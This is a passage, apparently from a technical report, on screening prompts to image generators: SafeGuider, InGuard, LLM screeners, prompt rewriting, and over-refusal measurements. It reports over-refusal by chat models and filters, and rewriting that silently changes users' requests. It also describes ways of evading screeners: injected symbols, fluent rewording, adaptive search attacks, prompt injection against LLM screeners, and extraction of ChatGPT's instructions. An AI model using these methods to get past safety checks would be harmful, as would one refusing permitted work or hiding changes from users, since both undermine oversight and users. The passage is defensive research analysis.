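Qi and colleagues published SafeGuider in 2025. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces an embedding with 77 rows of 768 numbers each, and SafeGuider uses only the row for the end-of-sequence marker, which the encoder adds after the last word. In all the prompts Qi and colleagues measured, this marker drew on the other tokens more than any other token did. This is expected because the encoder's original training used this row to represent the whole text when matching it with pictures.

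They then compared the rows for three groups of prompts, using a measure on which 0 means that two groups have the same distribution. Harmless captions scored 0.993 against prompts with injected strings of symbols, but only 0.496 against harmful prompts in natural, indirect language. Prompts with injected symbols are therefore easier to separate from harmless captions than indirectly worded prompts are.

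The recogniser is a neural network with three layers. It takes the 768 numbers and outputs a probability that the prompt is safe, and SafeGuider treats anything at or below 0.5 as unsafe. The training and test data came from 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 reworded harmful prompts and 2,000 prompts with injected symbols, with about 80% used for training. If *p*ᵢ is the safety score of prompt *i*, training minimises

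*L* = − mean over harmless prompts of log *p*ᵢ − mean over harmful prompts of log(1 − *p*ᵢ).

Taking a separate mean for each group gives the two equal weight, even though they differ in size.

Qi and colleagues tested the recogniser on nine sets of harmful prompts, six from sources they had not used in training. The table shows the range for each filter and how often it refused harmless captions from two collections.

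| Filter | Harmful prompts missed, lowest to highest | Refused, Conceptual Captions | Refused, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.9–99.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 2.1–85.2% | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| AWS Comprehend | 13.0–89.0% | 4.0% | 1.25% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 0.01–47.7% | 29.4% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 0.8–33.7% | 72.8% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider's recogniser | 0.01–5.48% | 0.70% | 0.15% |

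SafeGuider missed at most 5.48% of any test set on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On FLUX.1, a newer generator, it missed 6.44% of the set on which it had done worst. The commercial filters' miss rates ranged from 2% to 99%, and even a single product could go from catching nearly everything to catching almost nothing, depending on the set. These filters mostly did best on injected symbols and worst on fluent rewordings. A buyer who saw results from only one test set could misjudge any of the three.

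The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial products, which their makers did not design for image prompts. It also counts every prompt that passes as a failure, even if it would not have produced a forbidden picture. Wang and colleagues ran sexual prompts from I2P, the collection behind SafeGuider's 5.48%, through five recent generators, and only 3% to 16% of the pictures were pornographic by their definition. Qi and colleagues got about 65% on FLUX.1 with a nudity detector, so the share of forbidden pictures depends heavily on the generator and the definition.

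A larger doubt is that the recogniser may have learned partly to tell captions from image prompts. The harmless examples in both training and testing were mostly plain captions, such as a lady flying a kite in a park, whereas many of the harmful ones read like image prompts, with notes on lighting and style. The low refusal rates do not remove this doubt, because the second test collection also consists of captions. A developer should test SafeGuider on harmless prompts from real users before relying on those rates.

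Qi and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the generator and the defence. They multiplied the share of prompts that passed the check by the share of those that still produced harmful pictures. The result was 0.46% without adaptation. When an automated search optimised only for passing the check, 7.34% of prompts passed, but 13.33% of those produced harmful pictures, for a result of 0.98%. The highest result, 1.84%, came from a search that balanced passing the check with producing harmful pictures. Most prompts that changed enough to pass had lost their harmful content.

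This is better evidence than a fixed list provides, but the test covered only one collection of sexual prompts, and they were of the injected-symbol type that SafeGuider already handled best. That is why its worst adaptive result is lower than its worst ordinary one. An attacker who kept rewording prompts in fluent language would have tested a weaker part of SafeGuider's defense.

In the paper's table, the recogniser added about 0.04 seconds to a 65-second generation time. SafeGuider can also remove words from a flagged prompt and generate an image from what remains, which takes longer.

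### InGuard

Many newer open generators use language models with several billion parameters as their text encoders. A small classifier that reads the encoder's embeddings benefits from the encoder's training, so screening doesn't require running another large model. Wang and colleagues built InGuard on this idea in 2026 and tested it on five open generators.

InGuard averages the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens, whereas SafeGuider uses only one. A small network, with 6 to 16 million parameters depending on the generator, then gives the prompt three grades, for sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters. It assigned the right grade for sexual content to 93.0–93.8% of prompts, two to three points more than mE5, and raised false alarms on 3.8–6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% for mE5.

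Based on these grades, InGuard blocks the worst prompts, lets harmless ones through, and adjusts the embeddings of those in between to steer the generator towards a safe picture. A protected character alone never leads to a block at this stage.

A further check runs about halfway through generation. These generators learn to move from noise *x*₀ to a finished picture *x*₁ along a straight line, so that a point on the way is *x*ₜ = *t**x*₁ + (1 − *t*)*x*₀. At each step the generator predicts the direction of travel, *v*. InGuard uses it to estimate the finished picture early:

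*x̂*₁ = *x*ₜ + (1 − *t*)*v*.

A classifier checks this estimate in the generator's compressed format and stops generation if it finds a violation. This saves 50–56% of the generation steps for blocked requests. Requests that pass still go through every step, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect on total waiting time.

A test on 10,000 prompts compared InGuard with a conventional setup in which mE5 checks the prompt and a classifier checks the finished picture. A model wrote the prompts by describing real images, and another step added cartoon characters to some of the descriptions.

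| Result across the five generators | No guard | Conventional checks | InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that ended safely | 44.3–56.7% | 97.0–98.8% | 97.9–98.8% |
| Harmless requests blocked or altered | – | 9.3–10.6% | 2.6–4.5% |

The two arrangements are about equally safe, but InGuard interferes with harmless requests less often. Part of that gain probably comes from the settings, because the conventional system blocked every prompt above its thresholds, while InGuard adjusted many of them. A blocked request also counts as safe, so a system that refused everything would score 100% on the first row.

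The second row leaves out the many requests with a risky prompt whose picture would have been safe anyway. InGuard's prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of all requests whose unguarded picture was safe, nearly the same share as mE5 did. Most real traffic contains far fewer borderline prompts than this benchmark, so the flagged share should be lower in practice, but a provider would need to measure it.

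Wang and colleagues' results show that the generator's own embeddings are a good basis for screening ordinary requests. They leave resistance to adversarial rewording for future work, so their results provide little evidence about users who change their prompts to get past the screener.

### LLM screeners

An LLM screener receives the policy as text, along with the request and any context the system supplies, and writes a verdict. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. Developers can download and run either of its two versions, which have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how developers can write a policy for it with their own categories, definitions and thresholds. The models accept only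 text, so they can screen a prompt but not an uploaded photo.

According to Mozilla.ai's page on *gpt-oss-safeguard*, its software puts the policy in the system message, which carries the operator's instructions. The model reasons about the content in writing and ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

Suppose the policy consists of the four questions about real people, and a user asks for a photo of "our mayor" leaving the town hall in handcuffs. Earlier in the conversation, the user said that a theatre group needed a poster for a comedy set in an invented town. A good screener would reason roughly as follows:

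1. **Policy.** The picture would look like a photograph and show an invented arrest. Nothing in the request would give the invention away, so the verdict depends on whether it identifies a real person.
2. **Context.** "Our mayor" could mean a real official, but there is no name and no uploaded photo. The earlier messages suggest a character in a play.
3. **Inferred intent.** The user most likely wants to advertise the comedy.
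4. **Verdict.** Safe. The generator has no real mayor's face to copy and will draw a stranger.

A word list containing "handcuffs" would block this request. If the user uploaded a photo of the actual mayor, the system should refuse the same prompt, and the story about the theatre group should not change that. A text-only screener would need another component to describe the photo. Context can help clarify an unclear phrase, but it is weak evidence of the user's honesty because the user wrote it.

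An LLM screener can also skip the written reasoning and answer with one word. The operator can then turn the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, *z*ᵥ for "violation" and *z*ₛ for "safe", into a number between 0 and 1:

*s* = exp(*z*ᵥ) / (exp(*z*ᵥ) + exp(*z*ₛ)).

Scoring a prompt without written reasoning is faster and gives the operator a threshold to adjust. Written reasoning gives the model more room to work through exceptions and leaves a record that a reviewer can read, though the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. gpt-oss-safeguard lets developers choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

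The published scores are modest. CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard* summarises a test in which OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%. This scoring is harsh, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score only about 47% if its errors were independent. The scores are also more than a year old and do not come from image prompts.

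Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's finding that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, its policy-reading model, on complex tasks. OpenAI recommends the policy-reading model for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where a clear explanation matters more than speed. Many new image rules fit at least one of these descriptions.

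### What decides the choice

The table compares the four kinds of screener. The delays are rough orders of magnitude, and the real figures depend on the hardware.

| | Word list | Text classifier | Embedding detector | LLM screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Under a millisecond | Milliseconds | Milliseconds | Tenths of a second to several seconds |
| To change a rule | Edit the list | Label examples and retrain | Retrain, or edit the concepts | Edit the policy |
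| Needs the generator's internals | No | No | Usually | No |
| Can follow instructions in the prompt | No | No | No | Yes |

Written reasoning causes most of an LLM screener's delay. At 150 tokens a second, 300 tokens of reasoning take two seconds, a third of the time the fastest version of Images 2.6 needs to draw a picture. A provider could hide the delay by starting the picture while the screener works and discarding it if the screener refuses the prompt, but that gives up the main benefits of checking the prompt first.

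Screening a request often costs little compared with generating the picture. At hypothetical prices of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, a screener that reads 2,000 tokens of policy and conversation and writes 300 tokens would cost $0.00035 per request. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* puts the cost of a typical Images 2.0 picture at $0.04 to $0.35, so the check would add less than 1%. At 4 billion requests a week, it would still cost about $1.4 million a week, which is one reason for a large provider to use cheaper checks where it can.

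The choice of screener also depends on how often the rules change. Maginative reports that developers can update and deploy a written policy within hours, whereas retraining a classifier takes weeks. But one new sentence in a policy can change verdicts on unrelated requests, so the developer should rerun the whole test set after every edit.

The choice of screener depends partly on access to the generator. A company that runs an open generator on its own machines can read the embeddings and stop generation halfway, but a developer who uses OpenAI's API can do neither. That developer could run a separate text encoder and put SafeGuider on top of it, as Qi and colleagues suggest, but the detector would no longer work from the embeddings that steer the picture. InGuard's halfway check would also need a redesign for a generator that does not work by removing noise, such as the autoregressive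 one described in OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025).

An LLM screener is vulnerable to prompt injection. It receives the user's words in the same input as the policy, so text that looks like an instruction can influence its verdict. OpenAI seems to have expected something like this with DALL·E 3, since it told ChatGPT to replace the names of real people even if the user asked it to leave the prompt unchanged. ChatGPT also revealed its full instructions when The Decoder asked for them, so developers should assume that users may learn the policy.

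Several precautions reduce the risk. The developer can clearly mark the request as material to judge, and refuse or review it if the screener returns anything other than the two permitted verdicts. Text in uploaded images and retrieved web pages needs the same precautions. A second screener that does not follow instructions, such as a trained classifier, also helps. The other three kinds of screener have no instructions to override, but people can still evade them with wording that the screeners handle badly. A theorem also shows that for some models, no filter much weaker than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

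An LLM screener and a short word list are a sensible start for a children's drawing app built on OpenAI's API, with a few thousand requests a day. The developer has no access to the generator's internals and probably has few labelled examples, and running the screener at that volume costs very little.

A company that serves millions of requests from its own generator could run an embedding detector on every prompt and send only the flagged ones to an LLM screener. If the detector costs *c*₁ per request, the LLM screener costs *c*₂, and the detector flags a share *a* of requests, the average cost is *c*₁ + *ac*₂. Flagging 5% of requests would cut the LLM bill by 95%. But violations that the detector misses never reach the LLM screener. If the detector catches 95% of violations and the LLM screener confirms 95% of those, the pair catches only about 90%. The company should therefore set a low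 threshold for flagging and also send the LLM screener a random sample of the prompts that pass, to find out what the detector misses.

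## Rewriting a request instead of refusing it

When a screener finds a violation, the system can rewrite the prompt and draw something permitted instead of refusing. Many violating requests have only one forbidden element. Someone who wants a picture of a tennis player drinking cola on a beach for a party invitation may not care whether the can carries a real logo, but a refusal would reject the whole picture because of the logo.

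In the notation used earlier, a rewriter replaces the request *x* with a new prompt *R*(*x*), so the probability that matters becomes *q*(*R*(*x*)). Making this small is easy if nothing else matters, since a rewriter could turn every request into a bowl of fruit. It also has to keep what the user asked for. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, write the goal as an optimisation, which in this notation is

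minimise the average of *q*(*R*(*x*)), subject to Sem(*R*(*x*), *x*) ≥ *τ*,

where Sem measures how close the two prompts are in meaning and *τ* is the lowest closeness the provider accepts. A provider can estimate *q* with the checks it already runs. Sem is harder, because only the user knows which parts of the request mattered.

### What ChatGPT changed for DALL·E 3

In a single rewrite, ChatGPT added detail, replaced names and brands with generic terms, and specified attributes of people, such as ethnicity and gender, that the user had left open. OpenAI calls this last change grounding the prompt. It was meant to correct the generator, which by default drew mostly white, young and female people.

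OpenAI gives an example in the DALL·E 3 system card:

| | Start of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Before | "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" |
| After | "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii" |

The rewritten prompt kept the floral shirt, the shorts and the ukulele. OpenAI uses the original and rewritten prompts to illustrate a failure in the early version of DALL·E 3, which sometimes drew a public figure even after ChatGPT had removed the name. The rest of the prompt can still point the generator towards a particular person, and checking the new prompt against a list of names won't catch this because the name is gone.

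### The second rewriter that OpenAI left out

OpenAI tried GPT-4 and a version of the older GPT-3.5 that it had trained further for the task as the second rewriter, which would have revised ChatGPT's prompts again. It tested each model with the original instructions to ChatGPT and with instructions tuned for grounding.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewriting | GPT-4 rewrites again | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 rewrites again |
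|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (launched) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

These scores combine accuracy on several sub-tasks that represent OpenAI's ideal of how a rewriter should behave, so a score of 77.1 doesn't measure how many forbidden pictures got through. OpenAI says the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Related evaluations in the card test whether the rewriter adds race and gender to the prompts that need them, and in what proportions.

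Tuning the instructions alone gained 3.2 points, while adding a second rewriter gained 10.3 or 13.1, depending on the rewriter. OpenAI cited delay, performance and user experience as reasons for launching the version without a second rewriter, which scored 64.0. That seems reasonable for a chat product, since the second model would have delayed every user and many prompts contain no people. A developer could instead run the second rewriter only on prompts that mention people. The difference between the 10.3 and 13.1 gains may mean little, because OpenAI doesn't report the size of the test set.

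### What the user loses

OpenAI warned that rewriting may change the meaning of a prompt, carry biases of its own and go against what a user prefers. A rewriter that adds one attribute to one person can also alter other parts of the picture. In one of OpenAI's examples, adding the word "Japanese" to a prompt about an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park changed the man's ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him. In another, the prompt described a violinist and a guitarist but specified ethnicity only for the guitarist. Changing the guitarist from Asian to African changed the violinist too.

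ChatGPT applied the instruction to describe people diversely even to a prompt with no people in it. The prompt asked for tiny potato kings in a kingdom made of potatoes, and one version added two humans to the potato citizens, a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how rewriting affects results for people who know exactly what they want. They gave 1,893 participants a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with GPT-4's usual rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with much less rewriting. They then generated ten images for every prompt and measured their similarity to the target. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but the usual rewriting erased 58% of the improvement.

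Copying a picture is a hard test for a prompt rewriter because any detail it invents takes the result further from the target. Someone who types "a cat" and just wants a nice picture may welcome the added details. The experiment also didn't separate changes made for safety from those made for quality. But about half of DALL·E 3's advantage came from participants adapting their prompts by trial and error, which is harder when another model changes the words before the image is made. The participants didn't know their prompts could be rewritten.

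### Seeing the change

The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called the arrangement "essentially a stealth moderation system". The description fits the leaked instructions discussed earlier, one of which was to replace a public figure's name without mentioning the change.

Developers could see the rewriting more easily. On Azure, Microsoft returned the rewritten prompt in a field called revised_prompt, so a developer could log it beside the original and show the user the difference.

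OpenAI's API still has a field with this name, and the chat model automatically revises prompts for the image tool. In the documentation's example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, which the original left unclear, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. OpenAI says these revisions are meant to improve performance and doesn't mention safety there.

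The field contains the new wording but not the reason for it, so a developer who finds a name missing can't be sure that a rule removed it. The person who typed the request sees the new wording only if the developer displays it.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google had a much more public failure with Gemini, its chat assistant. Three weeks after adding a feature that could draw people, the company stopped Gemini from drawing them because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

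According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a type of person or a historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

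Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts, training the model, or both, so the case can't be attributed to rewriting alone. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) provides more direct evidence for DALL·E 3. Researchers added instructions about diversity to prompts for historical scenes. In the part of the test about race, 54.7% of cases became more diverse, and 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases, also became less accurate.

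OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 3 was to add attributes only when the prompt left them open. But a request for the astronauts of the first Moon landing mentions neither race nor gender, even though both are historical facts. A rewriter therefore needs to check whether the context already determines an attribute, as well as whether the user stated it. It also needs to check that the scene contains people, so that it doesn't add them to an image like the one of the potato kings.

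### Rewriting to prevent wrongful refusals

Rewriting might also help people whose requests are permitted but sound dangerous. For *OVERT*, a test set for over-refusal, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reword harmless prompts and then sent the new versions to three image systems. People judged that the rewording kept the original meaning in 66.2% of the prompts related to sexual content but only 44.0% of those related to illegal activities, a category that includes scenes for crime-themed video games.

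Refusals fell in every case, as the middle columns below show. But rewriting a prompt doesn't help the user much if the picture no longer shows what they asked for. If *A* is the share of rewritten prompts that the system accepts and *F* is the share that keep their meaning, the share that meet both conditions lies between max(0, *A* + *F* − 1) and min(*A*, *F*). The last column gives this range, calculated from the published figures.

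| Prompts and system | Accepted before rewriting | Accepted after | Accepted after, with meaning intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, Imagen 3 | 32.0% | 49.5% | 15.7–49.5% |
| Sexual content, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 63.5% | 93.0% | 59.2–66.2% |
| Sexual content, FLUX1.1-Pro | 38.0% | 58.1% | 24.3–58.1% |
| Illegal activities, Imagen 3 | 52.0% | 98.0% | 42.0–44.0% |
| Illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 26.0% | 97.0% | 41.0–44.0% |
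| Illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro | 27.5% | 54.0% | 0–44.0% |

For prompts about illegal activities on Imagen 3, rewriting cut refusals from 48% to 2% but probably left fewer users with the picture they had asked for. The system had accepted 52% of the original prompts, but it accepted at most 44% of the rewritten ones with their meaning intact. On DALL·E 3, refusals in this category fell by 71 percentage points, while the share of prompts accepted with their meaning intact rose by only 15 to 18 points. The ranges are approximate, partly because the original ChatGPT rates came from only 100 prompts per category.

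Cheng and colleagues noticed that Gemini tended either to add a safe context, such as an educational purpose, or to replace the sensitive term with a milder one. Adding context usually kept the prompt's meaning, which was often lost when the term was replaced. But the added context may be a justification the user never gave, and if the provider's screener reads only the new prompt, it may attribute that justification to the user.

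The test covered only harmless prompts, so it can't show how many forbidden ones would also have passed after being rewritten. A provider that rewrites prompts to reduce over-refusal should measure this too, and should still screen the original request. Theory doesn't remove the need for these checks, since there are impossibility results for filters that edit prompts as well as for those that block them.

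### Safe completion

OpenAI has since trained its models to look for a safe version of a request themselves. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI developed for text and used in GPT-5. It trains models on the safety of their answers, whereas earlier training taught them to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse.

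The model first learns from examples to choose between three responses. It answers harmless requests in full. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives only general information that stays within the rules. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour with the reward

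*r* = *h* · *s*,

where *s* scores how well the answer complies with the policy and *h* scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A complete answer to a forbidden request might have *h* = 1 but *s* = 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 earns 0.1, and a useful partial answer with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6 earns 0.6. (The numbers are invented.) A clear, well-reasoned refusal also counts as helpful, so the training gives the model a reason to be open about what it is leaving out.

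In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI applied safe completion to the thinking mode but not to the faster instant mode. It tested both with prompts designed to produce violating images. Of the 3,112 images instant mode generated, 685 were violating (22.0%), as mentioned earlier. Of the 6,944 from thinking mode, 464 were (6.7%). OpenAI attributes the difference to safe completion, although thinking mode also reasons and uses tools before it generates an image.

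The effect on what users would finally see was tiny. After OpenAI's checks on prompts and pictures, 99.1% of instant-mode images and 99.2% of thinking-mode images had ended safely. The checks caught 96.1% of the violating images from instant mode but only 87.5% of those from thinking mode. Most of the violations that safe completion prevented would probably have been caught by the checks anyway, and those that remained were harder to detect.

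The checks would have blocked 658 violating images in instant mode, 21% of all those generated, but only 406 in thinking mode, about 6%. In thinking mode, more of these requests therefore led to a permitted picture instead of an error. OpenAI didn't report how closely the safe pictures matched the requests, or whether the system told users that it had changed something. A text answer can include an explanation of what was left out, but with a picture the chat model has to add a separate note.

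The results for Images 2.5 suggest that a safe version is much easier to find for some requests than for others. OpenAI reports that 77.0% of adversarial prompts ended in a safe picture with one version of the new generator and 79.4% with the other, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0. The share was about 90% for political prompts but only 10.4% and 14.5% for sexual ones, and the system blocked nearly all the rest. A plausible explanation is that a political scene can often be kept without its deceptive element, while little may be left of an explicit request once the explicit part is removed. This remains uncertain because OpenAI doesn't separate requests that the system changed from those for which the generator happened to draw something harmless.

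### DiSCO: changing the prompt after a bad picture

DiSCO, published in August 2026, adds words after the user's unchanged prompt, but only when an image check has flagged the first picture. DALL·E 3 also made a second attempt after a flagged picture, but did so by steering the generator internally. DiSCO only needs to be able to send prompts and receive pictures.

To set it up, people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures from the generator. When a picture is flagged, a language model proposes possible next words (strictly, tokens) to add to the prompt, and the generator draws a quick, rough picture for each. DiSCO converts each rough picture into an embedding and scores it by

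*J* = ½ (average similarity to safe examples) − ½ (average similarity to unsafe examples).

The method keeps the four best versions, extends each with four new proposals, and repeats this until it has added twelve tokens. The first round takes 4 trial pictures and each of the other eleven takes 16, so a single request takes 180.

Zhang and colleagues tested DiSCO on four open generators and four existing defences, using adversarial prompts aimed at nudity. The average share of prompts that produced unsafe pictures fell from 32.9% to 18.8%. When they added the extra words to harmless captions, a standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts fell by about 5%. The added words sometimes brought in unrelated things common in training data, such as Minions.

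Much of the improvement may not come from the search. In a separate test on 340 prompts whose first pictures had all been unsafe, 63.1% still produced unsafe pictures after DiSCO, compared with 73.2% after random words were added. Random words therefore accounted for about 27 of the 37 percentage points of improvement, and the search contributed the other ten.

DiSCO also runs only on pictures that a detector has already flagged, and a provider could block those instead. Blocking them would bring the unsafe share, as measured by that detector, to zero. DiSCO is useful because it can give a careless user a harmless picture instead of an error, but 180 trial pictures is a lot of computation for that at commercial scale. The provider would also have to check the new picture, since many remain unsafe.

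### When to rewrite, and when to tell the user

Rewriting works best when the forbidden part is incidental and the user would probably accept a substitute, such as the plain red can. Refusing the request instead would not protect anyone better, and the user would lose a picture that the policy otherwise allows.

Refusing is better than rewriting when the forbidden part is the point of the request. A user who wants a caricature of a particular senator has no use for a picture of a generic politician, and a system that draws one has in effect refused while appearing to comply. Refusing is also better when the user has stated a harmful purpose. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should decline once someone clearly expresses an intent to cause harm, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed. It makes sense to apply the same rule when a user says a picture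 is meant to humiliate a classmate, even if the rewritten prompt would be mild.

Whether the system should tell the user about a rewrite depends on what changed. It doesn't need to announce lighting or background details that the user left open, though a curious user should be able to see the final prompt. If the system removes or replaces something the user specified, it should say so, because the user may otherwise blame the generator, keep rewording a request that can't succeed, or publish the picture without noticing the difference. It should also disclose attributes it adds to people in a historical, medical or news picture, where a reader may take them as fact. One sentence is enough, such as "I drew an unnamed player because I can't depict this person." The system could also offer the change before it draws, which takes an extra click but can avoid generating a picture the user doesn't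 want.

Such notices need not give much help to people probing the screen. They reveal that a rule applied, but anyone who asked for a famous face and received a stranger's can already see that. The notice can leave out the check, the score and the exact words that triggered it.

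## Balancing missed harms against over-refusal

The provider has to decide how strong the evidence against a request must be before the screener flags it and the system refuses or rewrites it. If the screener produces a score, the provider does this by choosing a threshold.

### One threshold, two errors

Let *s*(*x*) be the score of request *x* and *τ* the threshold. Recall and the false refusal rate both depend on *τ*:

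*r*(*τ*) = P(*s*(*x*) > *τ* | *V* = 1)

*f*(*τ*) = P(*s*(*x*) > *τ* | *V* = 0)

A system that refuses a request at a threshold of 0.8 also refuses it at 0.6, so lowering the threshold never reduces the refusal rate for either violating or permitted requests. In practice it raises both rates, because no real screener scores every violating request above every permitted one.

A language model that refuses in its own words has no visible threshold, but it can behave as if it had one. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models that take both text and pictures as input and answer in text. The test requests were 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless ones from a public collection. Attaching a blank picture, which contains no information about the request, made the models refuse more of both. Three of them did as follows:

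| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | 2.13 → 1.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | 2.43 → 2.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | 1.54 → 1.21 |

The last column is calculated from the other two with a standard formula,

*d* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*),

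where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, *d* is the distance between their centres. Moving the threshold leaves *d* unchanged, while a better screener has a larger *d*. For Gemma the blank picture did almost nothing except shift the threshold. Qwen also became worse at telling the two groups apart.

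### A million requests

A hypothetical service receives one million requests, of which 5,000 (0.5%) violate its policy. The table compares two screeners, each with 95% recall.

| | 5% false refusals | 0.5% false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Violating requests refused | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Violating requests missed | 250 | 250 |
| Allowed requests refused | 49,750 | 4,975 |
| Share of refusals that are right | about 9% | about 49% |

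Before screening, there are 199 allowed requests for every violating one, so the odds that a refusal is right are *r*/*f* to 199. For half of all refusals to be right, the screener has to refuse violating requests at 199 times the rate it refuses allowed ones. This ratio, *r*/*f*, is only 19 in the left column but 190 in the right.

A provider with the screener in the left-hand column can't get the results in the right-hand column by moving the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, raising the threshold until false refusals fall to 0.5% would also cut recall from 95% to about 76%, so the service would miss nearly 1,200 violating requests instead of 250. To reduce false refusals that far without missing more violations, the provider needs a screener that better separates violating requests from harmless ones.

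OpenAI reported an improvement of this sort in November 2026, when it released a new classifier for child sexual abuse images, described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI estimated that, on images that users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, of which about 300 would be abusive, so wrong flags would fall from 700 to about 220.

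### What chat refusals cost in GPT-4o image generation

Adding a second check that can refuse requests has much the same effect as lowering the first check's threshold for refusal. A request must now pass both checks, so the second can only add refusals, some correct and some mistaken.

OpenAI measured this tradeoff for GPT-4o image generation in 2025. It ran the same tests with only the checks on prompts and images, then with the chat model's own refusals added. On thousands of conversations that outside testers had written to get around the safeguards, adding the refusals raised the score for avoiding unsafe output (not_unsafe) from 0.955 to 0.971, but lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal (not_overrefuse) from 0.941 to 0.856. The table shows these scores as error rates and includes the results of OpenAI's two other tests.

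| Test | Unsafe output, without → with chat refusals | Over-refusal, without → with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Prompts reflecting real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe outputs but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. If both rates cover the same conversations, which OpenAI doesn't specify, the chat model added about five wrongful refusals for every unsafe output it prevented. The ratio was about eleven to one on the synthetic conversations and roughly one to one on the real-world prompts, though rounding makes the last ratio very uncertain.

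The unsafe rate was highest on the real-world prompts, which is odd because nobody had designed them to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't explain this, but it chose the prompts from across its safety categories, so they probably contained more risky requests than ordinary traffic does.

The increase in over-refusal also varied by subject. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, the chat refusals cut unsafe outputs on the testers' conversations from 8.6% to 4.8%, but over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, unsafe outputs fell only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and over-refusal rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. The policy on violence may be harder to apply, since OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional contexts and had to distinguish it from realistic gore.

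### OVERT

OVERT, which Cheng and colleagues released in May 2025, measures both missed harms and over-refusal in several companies' systems. Its main test uses 1,785 harmful prompts and 1,800 that look harmful but are allowed, 200 in each of nine categories.

The allowed prompts include requests for a picture of James Bond's driving record and a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger. Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write them, mostly by converting harmless questions that overcautious chatbots tend to refuse, and then to remove any it classified as harmful. To find prompts near the boundary, they sent each one eight times to the model Chameleon-7B and kept those that Chameleon refused often enough. They also used Gemini to edit the allowed prompts into harmful counterparts.

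Cheng and colleagues tested four generators, counting DALL·E 3 twice because they ran it both through the API and in ChatGPT. They counted a harmful prompt as handled safely if the system refused it or if at least two of three vision-language models classified the image as harmless.

| System | Allowed prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts that ended safely |
|---|---|---|---|
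| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
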